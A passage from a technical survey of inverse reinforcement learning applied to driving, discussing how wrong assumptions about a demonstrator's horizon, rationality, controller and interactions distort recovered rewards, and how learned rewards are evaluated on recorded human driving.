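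A simplified version without the hole, slipping or discounting shows roughly how large the error can be. With 25 possible combinations of prizes, the prior's log loss is ln 25, or 3.22. Suppose the near prize is worth 1 and the far one 4, and the short-sighted agent takes the near one. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 10, the probability of that choice is 1/(1 + e³⁰), or about one in ten trillion. A learner using this model has a log loss of 32.5 after seeing the choice once. A learner with the correct model can rule out only the combinations where the near prize is worth nothing, so its log loss falls slightly, to 3.00.

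The Boltzmann learner does less badly on other combinations, because it is right whenever the near prize is the better one. Its log loss averages 7.66 over the 20 combinations where the near prize is worth something. With β = 1 the average is 3.31, which is still worse than the prior. More observations of the same choice would make the learner more certain of the wrong answer.

### Models that are nearly right

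Chan and colleagues also tested a learner that assumed the right type of bias in the demonstrator but the wrong strength. In many cases it inferred the reward much better than a learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

Getting the type of short-sightedness wrong also did less harm than ignoring it. In one test, the demonstrator planned a limited number of steps, while the learner assumed a low discount factor. A second test swapped the two models. Both mismatched learners did significantly better than the Boltzmann learner. Both short-sighted models put most of the weight on the near future. A discount factor of 0.8, for example, gives all present and future rewards together the same weight as five undiscounted steps.

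That is a low standard, because the Boltzmann learner can do worse than the prior. The merge table shows that a learner that assumes the right type of bias but the wrong strength can also do worse than the prior. Errors in the assumed strength matter a lot in the merge, because the learner sees only one manoeuvre and each driver's choice switches abruptly at some weight. In the random decision problems, a learner with a slightly wrong horizon probably predicts most of the actions correctly.

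Chan and colleagues add that a learner still needs a precise model of a biased person to get more information from them than from a rational one. Learning that model from data is also difficult. They cite an attempt by Shah and colleagues (2019), which gave very limited benefit over assuming Boltzmann rationality. Shah and colleagues attributed this to their deep learning planner being more brittle than exact planning.

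### How much damage a small error can do

The general theory is more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study a learner who assumes the wrong model of the demonstrator's behaviour. They measure the distance between the true and recovered rewards with a STARC metric that runs from 0 to 1, and prove that the distance can be 0.5 or more however small the error in the discount factor. They describe rewards that far apart as nearly orthogonal, although a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

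The reason is potential-based shaping, which is harmless only for the discount factor it was built with. Suppose the motorway lane has a potential of 1,000 and the ramp has 0. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 can add 990 to the reward for entering the lane and −10 to every step spent there without changing its predictions. If the driver's discount factor is really 0.98, the harmless additions would be 980 and −20. The learner's reward is therefore 10 too high for every step that ends in the lane, and that error is larger than any reward in the toy merge. A potential of a million would make the error 10,000, and the demonstrations can't rule out either potential.

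Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors in the assumed dynamics, such as a wrong friction coefficient. They also show that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can matter. A Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 merges 50.25% of the time if merging is better than waiting by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01. The two rewards rank the options in opposite orders, but an observer would need to see a very large number of choices to tell them apart. Assuming the wrong noise level is harmless under their metric because it only rescales the recovered reward.

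*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that the standard models are not robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. But it classed two rewards as either equivalent or not, so it couldn't distinguish a small error from a large one.

These are worst-case results, and the ones about discounting and dynamics allow the reward to be any function. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problem, provided that the true reward is still allowed. The merging example limits the reward to a few features, so a slightly wrong horizon won't necessarily ruin the recovered weights, but an experimenter has to test this for the particular features and scene.

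### Assuming a shorter horizon on purpose

A wrong horizon can also be useful. Xu and colleagues, in their paper on the effective horizon, fix the demonstrator's discount factor and vary the learner's. They find that a learner with little data can learn a policy closer to the expert's if its discount factor is below the true one.

Their explanation is overfitting. Because more policies can be optimal at a higher discount factor, a learner that assumes one has more ways to fit a few observations and still be wrong elsewhere. A lower one reduces this risk but neglects distant rewards. Let γ₀ be the true discount factor and γ̂ the learner's. With probability at least 1 − δ,

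loss ≤ [2R / (1 − γ̂)²] × √(ln(|S||Π| / δ) / 2N) + R(γ₀ − γ̂) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)]

The loss is the largest amount of true return that the learned policy gives up in any state. R is the largest reward per step, N is the number of observed state-action pairs, |S| is the number of states, and |Π| is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ̂. The paper's statement of the theorem has 2δ where its derivation has δ, which makes almost no difference.

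With R = 1 and γ₀ = 0.99, the two terms change as follows:

| Learner's discount factor | Multiplier on the square root | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 200 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 20,000 | 0 |

Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 divides the multiplier by 25 and adds 80 to the second term. When data is scarce, the square root is large, so the lower discount factor gives the smaller bound.

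The theorem explains why a lower discount factor might help, but its bound is too loose to show how much it helps or when it stops helping. For a 10 by 10 grid with four actions, the paper's count of policies at high discount factors makes the logarithm in the bound about 121 if δ is 0.05. With 100 observations, the square root is 0.78. Using the same count for both discount factors, the bound is about 700 at 0.95 and 15,600 at 0.99, but no policy can lose more than 100, because that is the most any policy can earn. The bound also remains lower at 0.95 until there are about 3.5 million observations, although a deterministic expert's whole policy is known once every state has come up, which takes about 500 observations if states are drawn at random.

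Xu and colleagues tested the idea on four kinds of task with a true discount factor of 0.99:

- **Gridworld-simple:** 10 by 10 cells with four rewarded goals
- **Gridworld-hard:** 15 by 15 cells with six goals
- **Objectworld-linear:** a reward that is a weighted sum of features of nearby objects
- **Objectworld-nonlinear:** a reward that depends on those features in a nonlinear way

They generated ten environments of each kind and adapted two learners, a linear-programming method from Ng and Russell and maximum-entropy IRL. To choose a discount factor, they drew 20 candidates between 0 and 0.99. They used each to infer a reward from 80% of the demonstrations, then checked the resulting policy's actions against the other 20%.

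The best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four tasks, for both learners and for every amount of data. With limited data, raising the discount factor generally reduced the number of errors up to a point, then increased it sharply. Cross-validation chose policies almost as good as those chosen by an oracle that could check its actions in every state.

The bound implies that the best discount factor should rise steadily as data accumulates, but in the experiments it was high with very few demonstrations, dropped sharply as more arrived, and then rose gradually. Xu and colleagues suggest that with very little data, a longer horizon helps the learner extend what it has seen to neighbouring states.

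They scored each learner by the number of states in which its policy and the expert's chose different actions, not by how close the recovered reward was to the true one. A policy can match the expert's in every state even when the recovered reward is wrong. At a discount factor of 0, for example, a reward of 1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for everything else reproduces the expert's actions perfectly, but it doesn't show what the expert was trying to reach. With plentiful data, the linear-programming learner made few errors even at very low discount factors, because it could match the expert step by step. Maximum-entropy IRL couldn't do this because its reward had to be a weighted sum of features.

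The result doesn't conflict with the merging study because the two tested different things. Chan and colleagues changed the demonstrator's horizon, told the learner about the change, and measured how much the driving revealed about the true reward. Xu and colleagues changed only the learner's horizon and measured how well it predicted a far-sighted expert. In Xu and colleagues' test, a learner could predict the expert better with a short horizon and still recover a reward further from the true one.

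### Horizons chosen for speed

Some methods use a limited horizon because planning over the whole task is too slow. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) learns a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The learner samples many K-step control sequences from the current state and gives more weight to those with lower cost. It adjusts the cost so that the demonstrator's next K steps become more probable than the alternatives, carries out the first control, and repeats the process from the next state.

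One experiment varied K, the number of steps the learner looks ahead, in a 1,000-step task with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The true reward was available, so the behavior each recovered cost produced could be scored against the expert's average of 3,222. With K = 5, the learner improved quickly but stopped at about 1,100. It reached 3,072 with K = 20 and 3,083 with K = 100, but K = 100 took more than ten times as much simulated experience.

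In a car-racing game that the learner saw only as images, the method earned 40% of the expert's return, while the best competing method earned 9%. The car learned to keep to the centre of the lane and take sharp turns, but not to drive fast enough. The paper doesn't measure how close the recovered costs are to the true ones, and it warns that planning over short horizons may make a cost specific to the optimiser used to learn it.

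A horizon can also mark where the planner becomes simpler rather than where it stops. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) models a traveller who chooses among routes with some randomness for the first H road segments and then follows the single best route to the destination. This becomes maximum margin planning, an older method, at H = 0, a form of Bayesian IRL at H = 1, and maximum-entropy IRL when H has no limit. An earlier method by MacGlashan and Littman gave no reward beyond the horizon, so its planner is closer to the short-sighted driver in the merge.

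With a horizon of ten segments, the method gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, weighing all nearby routes and approximating the rest. The gain in accuracy is too small to be much evidence for this. With the simplest reward model, the method exactly matched 45.5% of driving trips in the test cities, compared with 45.2% for maximum-entropy IRL.

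Their headline improvements are much larger, at 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers, but they are measured against hand-tuned route costs. In the worldwide driving model, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. Most of that gain must come from learning the reward from 110 million trips, since other IRL methods came close to the same accuracy in the test cities. The true reward of real travellers is unknown, so matching their routes is the only available evidence that the recovered reward is right.

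### Inferring the horizon together with the reward

A learner can try to infer the horizon instead of assuming it. Economists have worked on this problem for decades under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the economists' methods with IRL in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They report that, without further assumptions, observed choices cannot simultaneously determine the reward, the discount factor and the person's beliefs about what each action leads to.

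Part of the problem is that there are more unknowns than observed quantities. In a decision problem with 10 states and two actions, perfect observation gives 10 choice probabilities, one for each state. The reward can have 20 different values, and the person's beliefs about the next state add 180 more unknowns.

Rawat and Rust give a reward that always fits. For a Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1, it is simply

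r̂(s, a) = log P(a | s)

The value of a state under this model is the logarithm of a sum over actions. Here the terms of that sum are the choice probabilities, which add up to 1, so every state has a value of 0. The discount factor only multiplies these zero values, so it has no effect on any choice, and an unrestricted learner can fit the driving perfectly with any discount factor. But the recovered reward is a shaped version of the true one, and Rawat and Rust point out that using this reward can lead to wrong predictions of behaviour when the dynamics change.

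Preferring the simplest combination of reward and behaviour model isn't enough to learn both from one data set either. Skalse and Abate cite a proof of this by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018).

Economists make progress by adding restrictions, such as limiting the reward to a few parameters, assuming that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, or fixing the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust report that, with correct beliefs and certain restrictions on rewards, Abbring and Daljord (2020) could identify the discount factor. Rawat and Rust also describe a study of professional tennis players in which the reward was known, with 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, so the researchers could infer what servers believed about their chances with each serve.

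A merging driver has no action with an obviously known reward. If an experimenter assumes a reward for one anyway and gets it wrong, the model can still fit the observed driving perfectly while giving wrong rewards and wrong predictions for new conditions. Limiting the reward to a few features is more natural, but it may leave out something the driver cares about.

In the merge, the learner could treat the horizon as another unknown. If it starts with a uniform prior over the 12 combinations of four speed weights and three horizons, and again sees only the manoeuvre, its log loss for the speed weight is 0.94 with a three-step driver, 1.03 with a five-step driver and 1.47 with a seven-step driver. The first two losses are higher than when the learner knows the horizon, but much lower than when it confidently assumes the wrong one. The third is slightly higher than the prior's 1.39, because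 the seven-step driver merges even at high speed weights, which the other two drivers do not.

### Checking how much the horizon matters

When there is too little data to infer the horizon, an experimenter can rerun the inference on the same demonstrations under several assumed horizons and check whether the weights change. After a single merge, with the same 1% allowance as before, the learner's average estimate of the speed weight is 0.8 if it assumes three steps, 1.2 if it assumes five and 1.9 if it assumes seven. Each estimate therefore reflects the assumed horizon as much as the driver's preference.

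After an overtake, the estimates are 3.0, 3.9 and 1.9. The 1.9 is the prior average, because the seven-step model gives overtaking a 1% probability at every speed weight. The experimenter should also check how probable the demonstrations are under each horizon. A very low probability at every weight suggests that the model of the driver is wrong. Predicting held-out actions is another useful check, but the gridworld experiments show that the horizon with the best predictions may not be the true one.

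If the recovered weights change a lot across the assumed horizons, the experimenter should report the whole range or collect demonstrations for which the horizons make different predictions. Weights that barely change may have stayed near their prior or starting values, so the experimenter should repeat the test with different priors or starting values.

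## How the choice of controller changes the result

Two controllers with the same planning horizon can still drive differently when optimizing the same reward, because they search for plans differently or have different limits on steering and acceleration. These differences can affect the demonstrations, the weights a learner infers from them, and the return a controller earns with the recovered reward.

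### How the demonstrator searches

In the first merging scene, the true weights give merging a return of −7, overtaking off the road −8 and driving straight on −10. A global search compares all three and selects merging. A local optimiser improves a single starting plan in small steps. If the starting plan leaves the road, the car will probably overtake, since no small change in steering turns an overtake into a merge. An MPC driver with a short horizon may also overtake, in its case because the plan ends before most of the lane penalty is incurred.

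Merging easily produces local optima. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026) simulates traffic in which every car's goal is to move into the left lane. Each car's cost is quadratic, but the collision constraints still create several local optima.

A learner that assumes a global search and already has the right lane and proximity weights will overestimate the speed weight from the overtake. With those weights, overtaking is the best of the three options only if the speed weight is between 1.33 and 3, and the true weight is 1. CIOC only checks whether small changes would have improved the drive, so an overtake by a driver with a speed weight of 1 is consistent with its model.

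Levine and Koltun compared the two kinds of learner on a navigation task. The reward had a peak in the centre of a plane, with four pits around it, and penalised large actions. They produced some demonstrations by searching for the globally best path, and others by starting with random actions and improving them to a local optimum. They varied the number of demonstrations and repeated each test eight times with random starting positions.

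CIOC converged to the correct behaviour with both globally and locally optimal demonstrations. Maximum-entropy IRL did not converge with locally optimal demonstrations, however many it received. Levine and Koltun attribute this failure to the method's assumption that every demonstration is globally optimal, although it also lost some accuracy by dividing states and actions into a grid.

CIOC ignores the options a demonstrator rejected, which is a disadvantage when the demonstrator has searched globally. In the merging scene, a driver who considered all three options and merged must have a speed weight below 1.33, but CIOC can't use this information.

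The local demonstrators in the navigation test optimised their whole path instead of a series of short plans, so the test also doesn't show that CIOC can handle an MPC demonstrator.

### The solver inside the learner

Many learners run their own controller during inference to simulate how a driver with the current weights would behave. In their energy-based study, Xu and colleagues compared three ways of generating this driving: their noisy sampler, the same procedure without noise (gradient descent), and the iterative linear quadratic regulator (iLQR), which repeatedly solves a simplified problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

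They tested all three on recorded highway driving from Massachusetts and from NGSIM, using a weighted sum of ten features as the cost. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the predicted position after three seconds, in metres:

| Method | Massachusetts | NGSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed, no steering | 1.023 | 3.075 |
| CIOC | 0.987 | 2.801 |
| iLQR | 0.786 | 0.969 |
| Gradient descent | 0.660 | 1.149 |
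| Sampling, average | 0.637 | 0.880 |

Sampling had the lowest error on both datasets. Gradient descent had lower error than iLQR on the Massachusetts data but higher error on NGSIM. Xu and colleagues think this is mainly because the Massachusetts roads curve more and the NGSIM cars accelerate harder. Comparing the solvers on only one dataset would therefore have given a misleading ranking.

The CIOC implementation used the same iLQR solver, so the gap between the CIOC and iLQR rows probably reflects how each method learns the weights. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to CIOC's Laplace approximation. The other differences are harder to interpret because each solver affected both the learned weights and the predictions made from them. In a simulation with known weights, an experimenter could separate these effects by learning weights with each solver, comparing the weights, and then using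 every solver to drive with every set of weights.

The solver's settings also affect the error. The average error was 0.636 metres with 64 sampling steps and 0.845 metres with two. The sampler sometimes failed to converge when the steps were larger in testing than in training, so Xu and colleagues recommend using the same settings for both. That is sensible for prediction, but a test with unchanged settings can't show whether the weights would work with a different solver.

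*Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) puts a complete driving planner inside the learner. In each planning cycle, the planner generates about 4,000 candidate trajectories, including lane changes, swerves and emergency stops. The learner applies maximum-entropy IRL to these candidates, treating the one closest to the human's path as the demonstration. If even the closest is too far from that path, Rosbach and colleagues exclude the cycle on the grounds that the automated car can't drive the way the human did.

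On test roads without other traffic, learning that started from random weights reduced the average distance between the planner's path and the human's by 73% on straight sections and 43% on curvy ones. When it started from weights an expert had tuned by hand, the reductions were 22% and 4%.

With this method, the demonstrations depend on the weights, because the planner discards low-value candidates as it searches and different weights leave different candidates to substitute for the human's path. These substitutes were 7% closer to the human's path on average when the planner used the expert's weights instead of random ones. In the merging test, if the planner never generated an off-road overtake, the learner would discard the overtaking drives or replace them with something milder, and would lose most of the evidence for a high weight on speed.

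### A limit that the learner doesn't know about

Even a perfect optimiser can produce misleading demonstrations if the car has a limit that the learner's model lacks. In the earlier one-action example, the reward is −a(u − 1)² − bu². Suppose u is the pedal position and also the speed that results, so a is the weight on reaching a speed of 1 and b is the weight on effort. The best action is

u = a / (a + b)

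A driver whose speed-to-effort ratio a/b is 3 presses the pedal to 0.75. If the pedal stops at 0.5, every driver with a ratio of 1 or more presses it to 0.5. A learner that doesn't account for the stop looks for weights that make 0.5 the best of all possible actions, so it infers a ratio of exactly 1, and more demonstrations only make that estimate more certain.

If the experimenter scores this estimate in the same car, the error is invisible. The recovered reward also leads to a pedal position of 0.5, so the normalised return is 1 whatever the true ratio. In a car without the stop, the recovered reward still leads to 0.5, but the best action is now higher. With an untouched pedal as the baseline, the scores are:

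| True ratio | Best action without the stop | Cosine similarity | Normalised return without the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.894 | 0.889 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.781 | 0.802 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.714 | 0.755 |

A learner that accounts for the stop does better because it infers only that the ratio a/b is at least 1. At the stop (u = 0.5), the slope of the reward is a − b, which can be positive because the driver may still want to press harder.

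To narrow that range, the experimenter needs a situation where the driver doesn't reach the limit. With a target speed of 0.6 instead of 1, the best action is 0.6a/(a + b), and a driver with a ratio of 3 chooses 0.45. The learner can then identify any ratio below 5. Anyone rebuilding the merge should therefore record how often the demonstrator's steering or acceleration reaches its limit.

### The controller that scores the reward

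A weak planner can also make a correct reward look bad. Suppose a local optimiser never finds the merge in the first scene and chooses between overtaking and driving straight on. All three rewards then make the car overtake:

| Reward | Normalised return, global search | Normalised return, local optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| True weights (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.67 |
| Estimate P (2, 1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
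| Estimate Q (1, 4, 1) | 1 | 0.67 |

An experimenter who used only the local optimiser and scored only Q would blame Q for a fault in the planner. Driving on the true weights with the same controller prevents this, because it splits the regret into two parts:

regret = (best return − return of the true reward with this controller) + (return of the true reward with this controller − return of the recovered reward with this controller)

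The planner causes the regret in the first bracket. With the local optimiser, the regret for P is 1 + 0, so P looks harmless. With the global search, it is 0 + 1, so this second controller is needed to discover that P contains an error that affects driving.

A short horizon can hide errors in a similar way. In the rough model of the merge used earlier, a three-step driver overtakes when the speed weight is above 1.04, a five-step driver above 3.75 and a seven-step driver above 8.13. If the true weight is 2 and the learner recovers 4, the evaluation gives:

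| Evaluating controller | Driving on the true weight | Driving on the recovered weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | overtakes | overtakes |
| 5 steps | merges | overtakes |
| 7 steps | merges | merges |

Only the five-step controller reveals that the recovered weight is twice what it should be.

The second bracket can be negative. In the toy merge from the start, a one-step controller waits when given the true reward and gets a return of −5. When given the shaped reward, it merges and gets −3, because the shaping makes up for its short horizon. A higher return from a recovered reward than from the true one is therefore a sign that the recovered reward suits this particular controller, not that it describes the driver's preferences better.

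The second controller should search differently from the first, and preferably have a different horizon too. For the merge, an experimenter could use the demonstrator's own MPC and a slow optimiser that plans the whole manoeuvre from many starting plans. If the estimates rank differently under the two controllers, the paper should report both sets of scores.

### Traffic that reacts

At a real ramp, unlike in Chan and colleagues' merge, a driver may push towards a small gap because the car behind is likely to brake. A learner that treats the other car's path as fixed would model the gap as opening regardless of what the driver did, so it could miss how willing the driver was to crowd the other car to create the gap.

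*Diversity in Action* (2020) measures this kind of error. It simulates two agents that respond to each other, then applies ordinary CIOC to each one separately, using 2,000 simulated runs. The first agent's true parameters were 0.40, 1.50 and 2.50, and CIOC recovered about 0.25, 1.03 and 1.95. The second agent's were 0.20, 1.00 and 3.00, and CIOC recovered about 0.12, 0.72 and 2.05. Rescaling can't explain the result, because the first agent's smallest parameter shrank by 38% and its largest by only 22%. But the cosine similarity between the true and recovered parameters is about 0.998 for the first agent and higher for the second, because it depends mostly on the largest parameters.

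Game theory can model drivers who take one another into account. In a Nash equilibrium, no driver can do better by changing only their own plan. An inverse dynamic game is the problem of finding the rewards under which the observed driving is such an equilibrium.

The learner has to assume how the drivers interact as well as how each one plans. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Inga, Bischoff and colleagues, 2019) derives separate methods for three cases. In the Pareto-efficient case, no driver can do better without making another worse off. In an open-loop Nash equilibrium, each driver commits to a sequence of actions at the start. In a feedback equilibrium, each driver's actions depend on the current state.

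Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, tested whether a learner can recover known objectives from noisy recordings. They chose cost weights for every driver, computed an open-loop equilibrium and added measurement noise. They made 40 recordings at each of 22 noise levels, or 880 per scenario. One scenario had two cars avoiding a collision, and the other had five cars on a highway. The learner saw a single 25-second interaction each time.

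Their method estimates the trajectory and the weights together, requiring the trajectory to be an equilibrium for those weights. The baseline first reconstructs the trajectory from the noisy data, then finds the weights under which that fixed trajectory comes closest to satisfying the equilibrium conditions. CIOC also takes the recorded trajectory as given.

Without noise, both methods recovered the true weights in the two-car scenario. As noise increased, the baseline's cosine error rose quickly, while the joint method's rose slowly. In 104 of the 880 cases, the baseline's weights were so poor that the researchers couldn't compute an equilibrium from them. This happened in 218 cases when the learner couldn't observe the cars' speeds, but it never happened with the joint method.

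On the five-car highway, hiding the cars' speeds barely changed the baseline's parameter error but made its predictions of their positions much worse. Peters and colleagues explain that some parameters affect the trajectory more than others. The comparison gives convincing evidence about noise, but it uses one set of true weights per scenario, and the learner assumes the same kind of equilibrium that generated the data.

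That assumption may not suit real drivers, who watch one another and adjust. Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues point out in *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (2023) that open-loop plans can still capture interaction if the drivers replan repeatedly. They also extend the method to interactions still in progress.

*LUCIDGames* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2020) had already estimated objectives during the drive. Its automated car keeps a Gaussian distribution over three parameters for each nearby driver: desired speed, desired lane and aggressiveness, which is set by the penalty for being close to other cars. At every time step, the car solves the game for several guesses of these parameters and gives more weight to those that predicted the next state well.

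Fifty simulations with randomly chosen starting states and true parameters covered overtaking, ramp merging and avoiding an obstacle. Over 12 seconds, the median error fell by a factor of 100 for desired speed and 20 for desired lane, but only by half for aggressiveness, which the learner can't infer while the cars are far apart.

Within one second, the car's predictions nevertheless became about as accurate as those of an "oracle" given the true objectives. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that every parameter is right. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) sensibly scores a five-car ramp merge on parameter error as well as collisions and trajectory error.

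The oracle is also a good example of scoring the true reward with the same controller. Its predictions were imperfect, partly because of noise and partly because it predicted open-loop plans while the simulated drivers kept replanning. Without the oracle, a reader might have attributed the remaining error to the estimated objectives.

A learner can also err by overestimating what the other driver knows. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (2025) simulates two automated cars merging, each unsure how aggressive the other is. When each car treated the other as an expert who already knew everyone's objectives, both learned the wrong parameters and came dangerously close to each other. When each accounted for the other still learning, the estimates quickly converged to the true values. The researchers selected this single scenario, so it shows that the problem exists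 but not how often it occurs.

### Other vehicles and other dynamics

A reward can explain one car's driving perfectly and still fail in another car. In the pedal example without the stop, a driver with a ratio of 3 chooses a pedal position of 0.75. A reward of 1 for that position and 0 for any other explains this choice as well as the true reward does. In a more powerful car that reaches twice the speed at the same pedal position, the true reward leads to a pedal position of 0.46, while the other reward still leads to 0.75. The car then goes much too fast, and its normalised return is 0.61.

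Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that a reasonable-looking way of choosing among the rewards that fit an expert's behaviour can lead to the same problem. Picking one arbitrarily is risky, and guarding against the worst case can be too cautious, so they average over a bounded set of the rewards that fit and call this average the centroid.

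For an expert who always acts optimally, the rescaled centroid is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others in every state the expert visits. For one model of a noisy expert, it is the logarithm of each action's probability, which is the always-fitting reward that Rawat and Rust describe. Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with the centroid in the original environment gives behaviour that is optimal under the true reward, so the centroid would get a perfect score if tested there.

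They then tried it in a grid with reversed controls, where the action for "left" moved the agent right. The agent tended to repeat the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited, even though those actions now had the opposite effect. If such a reward were transferred from a small car to a lorry, it would favour braking where the small car braked, as plain imitation does. Averaging is defensible when nothing else is known, but it can't supply the missing information about what the expert wanted.

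Demonstrations under other dynamics can supply some of the missing information about the reward. Villin and colleagues prove a two-part bound on the loss in a new environment. The first part shrinks with more demonstrations. The second comes from aspects of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the training environments, so more demonstrations in the training environments can't reduce it. If the learner is wrong about how the expert acts, for example about its noise level, the bound grows in proportion to the expert's suboptimality.

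Sometimes the most useful environments are those where the expert fails. In a set of 100 random mazes, Villin and colleagues' learner often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, from which the learner could infer that no reachable cell was worth more than the others. The learner did as well with 20 demonstrations in mazes it chose as with 100 in mazes taken in turn.

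Small changes in dynamics may have little effect on cost. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) recovers cost parameters in a simulated driving game, then adds random errors to both the parameters and the dynamics. The median change in cost grew in proportion to error size up to 0.075, and much faster beyond that. Because the test changed both at once, it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the dynamics alone.

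The merging simulator could be used for a cleaner test. An experimenter could collect demonstrations under two or three friction coefficients and acceleration limits, keep the recovered weights fixed, and score them in a vehicle whose settings were not used in the demonstrations. Running the same controller in that vehicle with the true weights would show how much of any loss comes from the recovered reward.

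## Checking rewards learned from recorded human driving

When the demonstrators are people, their true reward weights are unknown, so researchers can't run those weights through a controller for comparison. Instead, they check how well the recovered reward predicts how people drove, preferably in recordings that the learner hasn't seen.

Papers often call the recorded trajectory the "ground truth", but it is ground truth only for where the car went, not for the driver's reward. For example, if a driver wants to merge ahead of a lorry but the gap closes, the recording shows a merge behind the lorry.

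### Summary statistics

Levine and Koltun also tested CIOC on human driving in a simulator. From sixteen 13-second examples, they learned rewards for three styles: an aggressive driver who cuts in front of others, an evasive one who drives fast but keeps clear, and a tailgater. They then compared the driving that each reward produced with separate human demonstrations from the same starting states. "Close" in the table means within two car lengths:

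| Style | Driver | Average speed (kph) | Time close behind (s) | Time close in front (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Aggressive | human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Evasive | human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgater | learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| Tailgater | human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

The learned rewards clearly separate the styles, but the car driven by the tailgater's learned reward is 15% slower than the human and never drives close in front of another car. It may have stayed behind slow cars that the human would have passed.

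If a driver's reward were a weighted sum of the statistics, learned driving that matched them all would earn as much reward as the human driving, whatever the weights. Abbeel and Ng built their method on this guarantee. It covers only the scenes tested, and because it holds for any weights, a match can't show which weights are right. Averages of speed and closeness also leave out a lot. For example, driving at a steady 115 kph gives the same average speed as constantly alternating between 80 and 150 kph.

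### Distance and likelihood

A stricter check compares individual trajectories. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) learned a separate reward for each of 100 drivers in the NGSIM recordings of US Highway 101. They cut each driver's recording into 50 five-second clips and used 35, chosen at random, for training and the other 15 for testing. For each clip, they generated about 30 candidate trajectories with different lanes and final speeds, and applied maximum-entropy IRL to them.

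Their main score, "human likeness", is the distance between the human's final position and the nearest endpoint among the three candidates that the learned reward makes most probable, so lower is better. It averaged 2.07 metres with personal rewards and 2.68 metres with one reward for everyone. A standard pair of traffic models scored 4.50 metres, and a constant-velocity baseline scored 4.99 metres.

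The last two methods had one attempt each, while the learned rewards had three. Candidates whose final speeds differ by 1 metre per second end about 2.5 metres apart, so two extra attempts can easily reduce the error by a couple of metres.

The test clips also aren't independent of the training clips. The recordings last 50 to 70 seconds, but 50 five-second clips add up to 250 seconds, so the clips must overlap. Almost every test clip therefore shares some driving with a training clip. This probably favours the personal rewards over the shared one, which the researchers trained on 150 clips from only 20 drivers. A cleaner test would hold out a continuous stretch of each recording.

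The other cars' recorded paths can also reveal what the human driver did. If a driver behind braked to let the human in, the recording already contains the gap. When Huang and colleagues replaced the recorded paths in the test with forecasts, the error rose to 2.32 metres for personal rewards and 2.72 metres for the shared one, and the advantage of personal rewards shrank by a third.

Likelihood uses the probability the model gives to the recorded trajectory, so it reflects the model's confidence. With personal rewards, the average log likelihood on the training clips was −2.06, which corresponds to a typical probability of 13%, compared with 3% if 30 candidates were equally likely. These numbers depend on the candidate list, so they can't be compared with likelihoods from a study that uses another planner.

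Huang and colleagues also show why likelihood must be measured on held-out data. In one variant, the surrounding cars kept to their recorded paths instead of reacting to the candidate trajectory. For the shared reward, this improved the training log likelihood from −2.41 to −2.38 but worsened the test error from 2.68 to 3.17 metres. They suggest that cars that can't react make some possible manoeuvres look like crashes, so the learner compares the human's choice with the wrong alternatives.

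### Agreement on decisions

Some studies score decisions separately from position error. A predicted car can make the right decision and still end 5 metres from the human driver's position because it drove 1 metre per second too fast. Early in a merge, it can also be close to that position while heading for the wrong gap.

Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split driving into a choice and its execution. A merging driver chooses whether to go in front or behind, and a driver already in the lane chooses whether to yield or pass. They used CIOC to learn a reward for carrying out each choice, then learned another reward for making the choice. They used 134 ramp merges on Interstate 80, training on 80 merges and testing on the other 54.

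From the test merges, the researchers took 2,000 short excerpts and predicted the probability of four possible motions in each, one of which was the recorded motion. They compared their method with a hidden Markov model and a neural network. Lower scores are better:

| Part of the score | Markov model | Neural network | Hierarchical IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the recorded motion | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.112 |
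| False alarms about aggressive motions | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| Missed dangerous motions | 0.136 | 0.130 | 0.070 |
| Reported total | 0.255 | 0.236 | 0.205 |

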